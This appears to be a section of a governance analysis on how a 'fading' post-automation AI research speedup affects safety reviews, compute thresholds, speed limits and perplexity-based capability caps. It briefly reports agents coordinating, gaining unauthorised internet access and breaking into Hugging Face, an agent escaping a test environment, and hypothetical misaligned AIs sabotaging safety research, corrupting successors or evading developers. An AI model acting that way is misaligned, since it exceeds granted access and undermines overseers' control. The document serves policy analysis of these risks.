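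AI researchers make it possible to vary labour as well, as in Trammell's proposal to give groups of different sizes the same problem. In the main model, if a group's size L stays fixed for a time t and its discoveries don't improve the AI researchers themselves, software eventually grows in proportion to

(L^p × t)^(1/β)

Doubling the size of the group then adds r = p/β doublings of software, and doubling the time adds 1/β. An experiment that varied both could estimate r, and dividing the first result by the second would give p. With each group's chips fixed, the estimate of r would also include any loss from a shortage of compute for experiments.

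The differences would be much larger than those in the trend of doubling times. If one group were 100 times the size of another, its software would end up about 63 times as good if r was 0.9 and 158 times as good if r was 1.1. But this holds only if both groups improve their software far beyond its starting point. A small test problem might run out of possible improvements first, which would make the measured r too low.

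Results from small problems may not apply to the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an improvement works at the frontier could require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. They also warn that experiments might rely on a flawed model. For instance, an r measured over the first few doublings may not hold for the next twenty.

Today's automated researchers may also be unrepresentative of fully capable ones. If they are good at routine improvements but poor at finding new methods, they would run out of ideas sooner, and the estimate would again be too low.

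A critic in the online discussion of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The critic would rather study what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its limited ability to learn on the job. Studying these obstacles would help predict when full automation will arrive and how large the first jump will be, but it would provide less information about r.

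Companies could reduce several of these problems by repeating the same experiment with each new generation of AI researchers. If the estimate of r kept rising as the researchers became more capable, the early values would be poor guides to full automation. An estimate that stayed about the same across several generations and on larger problems would be much more credible than a trend fitted to the first few doublings after the jump.

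## Why a fading speedup matters for safety and governance

In the first few months after full automation, a company may be unable to tell a fading speedup from an explosion. For safety, the difference matters less at that stage than it does later, because both begin with the same jump in pace. Even a speedup that fades could take AI past the best human researchers before anyone had finished testing the system that started it. (Figures in this section without a named source are new calculations. They assume a fixed stock of chips, an initial speedup of 8, r = 0.7 and p = 0.3, except where other values appear.)

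### What 2 to 5 OOMs of software would add

If r is between 0.4 and 0.7, software improves by roughly 2 to 5 orders of magnitude in the first year. Greenblatt's guess about the effects of a million-fold gain in effective compute is the most concrete guide to what that means. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper applies his guess to a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would end up with 30 million AI researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one.

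The million-fold gain equals about 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software progress. The table scales Greenblatt's guess down in proportion to the number of OOMs, so half as many would give half the lead in ability and the square root of the increase in copies and speed.

| OOMs of software | Gain in effective compute | Increase in copies | Increase in thinking speed | Lead over the top expert (1 = gap between top and median experts) |
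|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.4 |
| 3 | 18-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.6 |
| 4 | 46-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 5 | 120-fold | 11-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 14 | 1 million-fold | 1,000-fold | 4-fold | 3 |

At an r of 0.7, the first year brings 4.6 OOMs. The company would then have about 270,000 AI researchers, each thinking 47 times as fast as a person. Each would be about as far ahead of the best human expert as that expert is ahead of the median expert. This is far less than the million-fold case.

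*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a different yardstick, in which a thousandfold gain in effective compute (three OOMs) produces a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Five OOMs of software gains would be about one and two thirds such jumps, and two OOMs would be about two thirds of one.

Both conversions are rough. The last column of the table is the least well supported, because nobody knows how to measure how far an AI system is ahead of the best human expert, or whether that lead would grow evenly. Both also assume that effective compute will keep producing as much ability as it has in the past.

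### Whether the gains would spread beyond AI research

Reed (2026) doubts that assumption in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed thinks that models become good at what they get to practise, and that AI companies lack the data to practise most things. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet holds plenty of writing about negotiating or running a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

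Reed also doubts that automated researchers could make up for this with simulations. The researchers couldn't check whether success in a simulation matched success outside, and some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until a product reaches the market. AI that improved itself in isolation would keep scoring higher on the company's own tests while its ability elsewhere hardly changed. AI that learned quickly on the job could master new fields soon after leaving the data centre, but Reed thinks the automated researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

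This objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, while progress in biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback. They also think AI might become superhuman at cybersecurity and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

Reed concludes that AI policy's growing focus on what companies do with AI internally may be misplaced. This conclusion goes too far if the main danger comes from skills that AI can practise on a computer. An AI system excellent at AI research and breaking into networks could evade its developers without knowing how to run a company.

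### The safety argument

The case for worrying about a fading speedup rests on three premises:

1. At full automation, AI already matches top human researchers.
2. Most of the extra progress comes early.
3. Testing, safety research and legislation take calendar time.

If all three premises are true, capability rises fastest when people have had the least time to check it. None of the premises requires r to be above 1.

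If the first premise holds, a year or two of progress could produce systems whose work no person can fully check, whereas the same amount of progress from a weaker starting point would produce a better assistant. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. The first premise is a little stronger than the definition of full automation, which only requires each AI system to match the researcher it replaces.

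The second premise depends on the initial speedup. With a speedup of 2 instead of 8, software would improve by only 1.0 OOM in the first six months, compared with 0.6 at the old pace. People who expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to keep the initial speedup small therefore have good reason to worry less. Long training runs would also delay the early gains.

The third premise is only partly true, because AI can speed up some defences too. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although Chan and colleagues point out that human organisations may still slow the defenders down. The mismatch is worse in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make and distribute vaccines and give them to each patient.

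Ord adds two dangers that come from the feedback loop itself. A single misaligned AI system doing the research could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between models would also remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A fading speedup could produce such a jump if the first discoveries could not be used until a new training run.

#### Whether a fade counts as an explosion

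Much of the economic literature uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for accelerating progress. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also allow for an explosion in which automation makes progress much faster but the pace never rises again.

A fading speedup can meet the broader definition, though it is borderline at the central values. At those values, the first six months bring 2.5 years of software progress but only 1.2 years of total AI progress, or about 1.7 if computing power grows fourfold a year. With an initial speedup of 32 and fixed chips, the first six months bring 2.7 years of total progress. A law or company policy that applied only to accelerating progress could miss all these cases. One that applied to a given amount of progress within a given period would cover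 them without requiring regulators to estimate r first.

### A six-month review

Suppose a government or an outside auditor starts a six-month safety review on the day a company reaches full automation, and the company keeps working during it. By the end of the review, software has improved by 3.0 OOMs, which would have taken 2.5 years at the old pace. By Greenblatt's conversion, the company can run about four times as many AI researchers. The AI researchers' lead over the top human expert has grown by more than half the gap between top and median experts.

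The same review would be much less out of date if it started at another time.

| Start of the six-month review | OOMs of software during the review | Years of software progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| At full automation | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Six months later | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One year later | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Two years later | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A review that started at full automation would have to finish in 25 days to be as up to date as a six-month review was before automation. A review that started a year later could take a little over three months.

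The figures depend heavily on the inputs. Six months would bring 1.4 years of software progress if r were 0.4 and 3.4 years if it were 0.9. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, the best model at the end of the review would be only about one year of software progress ahead. The reviewers would then face the familiar problem of having tested the previous model, and they would also have missed the training of its successor, including any decisions the AI researchers made about how to train it.

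Legislation usually takes longer than a review. A law that took two years to pass would arrive after 6.4 OOMs of progress, nearly half of it in the first six months. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Many proposed AI regulations apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson warn in their Forethought report that rapid software progress would quickly make such thresholds outdated for the leading developers. Regulators would need to track companies' research and test the most powerful systems those companies use internally.

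Davidson and Houlden's threshold for training the first AI system able to automate research is 10²⁸ FLOP. Six months after full automation, a company could train an equally capable model with about 1/18 of that compute, or roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After a year, it would need about 1/80. At the pace of software progress before automation, the requirement would fall only to about 1/3 in a year.

The compute threshold would fail in two ways. A company with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its models without using more compute, so nothing would trigger a new review. Other developers who learned or stole its methods could also train dangerous models below the threshold. Adjusting the threshold regularly might keep up with progress once it had slowed, but yearly adjustments would be far too slow at the start.

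### A leader's temporary margin

Self-improvement widens the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind, and Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But when r is below 1, the gap widens at first and then narrows.

Chan and colleagues cite a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a rival reaches full automation four months after the leader and then follows the same path. Four months of software progress at the old pace is 0.4 OOMs, but the leader is 2.3 OOMs ahead when the rival reaches full automation. The lead then falls to 1.0 OOM by the end of the leader's first year of full automation and 0.5 by the end of its second, because the leader is working on harder ideas. If r were a constant 1.1 instead, the lead would be 3.6 OOMs when the rival reached full automation and 6.6 by the end of the leader's first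 year.

A rival that survives the first year therefore has a good chance of catching up, but a temporary lead may be enough to do lasting damage. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and how rivals who fear this might act first. If everyone knew that the lead would shrink, rivals would have more reason to wait, but the leader would have more reason to use its advantage quickly. In the first months, neither side could be sure whether the lead would shrink.

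A fade might also change who holds power over time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If further progress also needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have more influence. If a software speedup faded before better chips arrived, power could be concentrated among those owners at first, and some could then shift to the companies in those four countries.

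### Automating safety research as well

AI could also speed up safety research, in principle as much as it speeds up everything else. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working autonomously have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. If a company gave safety research enough of its AI labour and chips, safety might keep pace with capability.

How much AI speeds up safety research depends heavily on how much of the time goes to things AI can't speed up, such as observing systems in use or waiting for people to agree on a decision. If these take up half the time and AI makes the rest of the work eight times as fast, safety research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Software progress starts out eight times as fast and takes about 15 months to slow to that level. If they take up only a tenth of the time, safety research becomes 4.7 times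 as fast, and software progress slows to match it after three months.

The fade helps safety research catch up in pace, but the backlog from the early months remains. People also have to be able to trust its results. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. Misaligned AIs doing safety research could do poor work on purpose, and the people checking it would be the same people who were struggling to keep up.

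### What a fade gives back

A burst that fades gives regulators and companies time to adapt, whereas in an explosion every delay would put them further behind. If a law arrives two years after automation, software is by then improving only about 1.2 times as fast as it did before automation. Regulators could then set rules without expecting them to be obsolete within weeks, and companies could return to testing each model properly.

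However, the AI systems stay as capable as the burst made them, even after the pace of progress returns to normal. A fade therefore helps most with problems caused by the speed of change, such as a backlog of reviews or workers who need time to retrain. It helps much less with the danger that a highly capable system escapes control or is misused, because that danger remains as long as the system exists. The slower pace gives society time to reduce that danger only if nothing irreversible has happened first.

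In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a broader reason to expect less disruption. They take the automation of AI research seriously and think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, two years of extra progress would take much longer than two years to reach hospitals, courts and factories. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would be useful whatever the value of r.

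This is a good argument about the economy, but it applies less to the AI companies themselves. They use their newest systems first, and those systems can do harm even if no other organisation adopts them. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. As Chan and colleagues describe, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slow adoption of AI wouldn't prevent such incidents, though more resilient institutions would limit the damage.

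### Responses to a burst that starts at full speed

If progress were fastest on the first day of automated AI research, some of the responses that governments and companies are considering would still work, but others would take effect only after much of the speedup was over.

#### Safeguards before automation

Eth and Davidson recommend putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI takes over the research. A fading speedup makes these early safeguards more valuable relative to later measures, because the first months are the fastest and the least understood. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes enforced pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels. A six-month pause delays later progress by six months whenever it happens, but a pause at full automation lets reviewers finish before the company moves on. If the pause starts six months later, three orders of magnitude of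 progress will already have happened.

Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, so that AI systems can't steal model weights or act outside the company. They also want emergency plans for pausing particular research at data centres. Companies and governments would have to bear the cost of building and testing all of this before they know whether full automation will bring a large jump.

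#### Reporting of internal progress

Outsiders can't respond to a burst of progress they don't know about, and companies will probably use the first systems that automate research internally before anyone else can use them. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and auditors, with the strictest rules for companies whose AI is best at AI research. They also suggest that independent evaluators work inside some companies.

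Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Reports would have to be frequent, because at full automation a quarterly report would arrive after 1.8 OOMs of software progress, which would have taken a year and a half at the old pace. They would also be more useful if certain results automatically triggered a response. A sudden jump in the pace of research would be a better trigger than evidence that the pace is still increasing, which might take months to appear and would never appear if the speedup faded.

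#### Speed limits

Both Ord and Chan et al. mention limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose a rule limited software progress to twice its old pace. In the first six months, software would improve by 1.2 OOMs instead of 3.0. The rule would slow progress for a little under two years, until research was no longer fast enough to exceed the limit. By then, the company's software would be at a level it would have reached about 11 months earlier without the rule.

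A speed limit therefore has fairly small downsides if r is below 1, because it slows the dangerous early period and then stops restricting progress. If r were above 1, the limit would become more restrictive over time, and companies would have a growing incentive to break it. The limit would also postpone the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to impose a limit, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

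Enforcement would be hard. A monthly limit requires monthly measurements, but a new model can deliver several months of discoveries at once. The calculation also depends on the company slowing its research. If it only delayed using its discoveries, it could release them as soon as the limit allowed.

#### Limits on capability

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities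 grew.

Thresholds like these suit a fading speedup because they depend on what AI can do, so companies and regulators can apply them without knowing whether progress is accelerating. If each threshold required 1 OOM more software progress than the last, an unrestricted company would reach the first about 44 days after full automation and the next three at intervals of 59, 80 and 107 days. If the company had to spend six months demonstrating its safeguards at each threshold, it would improve software at about 1.7 times the pace before automation.

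But the first threshold has to come early enough. OpenAI wants it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but hasn't said where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman argue that companies must follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, hurt it competitively.

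The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a basis for common limits the week before. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit based on perplexity would account for more efficient training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute for this reason.

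In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. He supports shared measures and wants to prevent self-improvement without human oversight. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan also pointed out that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but had a capability score of only 137. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

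This weakness matters especially in a burst, because many of the first improvements after automation would probably come from reinforcement learning, better tools and other changes to existing models, which a perplexity limit would not cover. Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a higher risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

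In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also show that perplexity is easy to manipulate. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

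Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. If a cap kept a company's AI researchers from improving at all for the first six months after automation, those researchers would still discover about 1.8 orders of magnitude of improvements. The company could apply these all at once when the cap ended, or someone could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still think the cap would do more good than harm, because it would provide more time and establish a standard that companies could improve. They would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

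Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside perplexity: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring the initial jump. A limit on this speedup could take effect as soon as research is automated, before the extra research had produced a more capable model, but companies and auditors would first have to agree on how to measure it.
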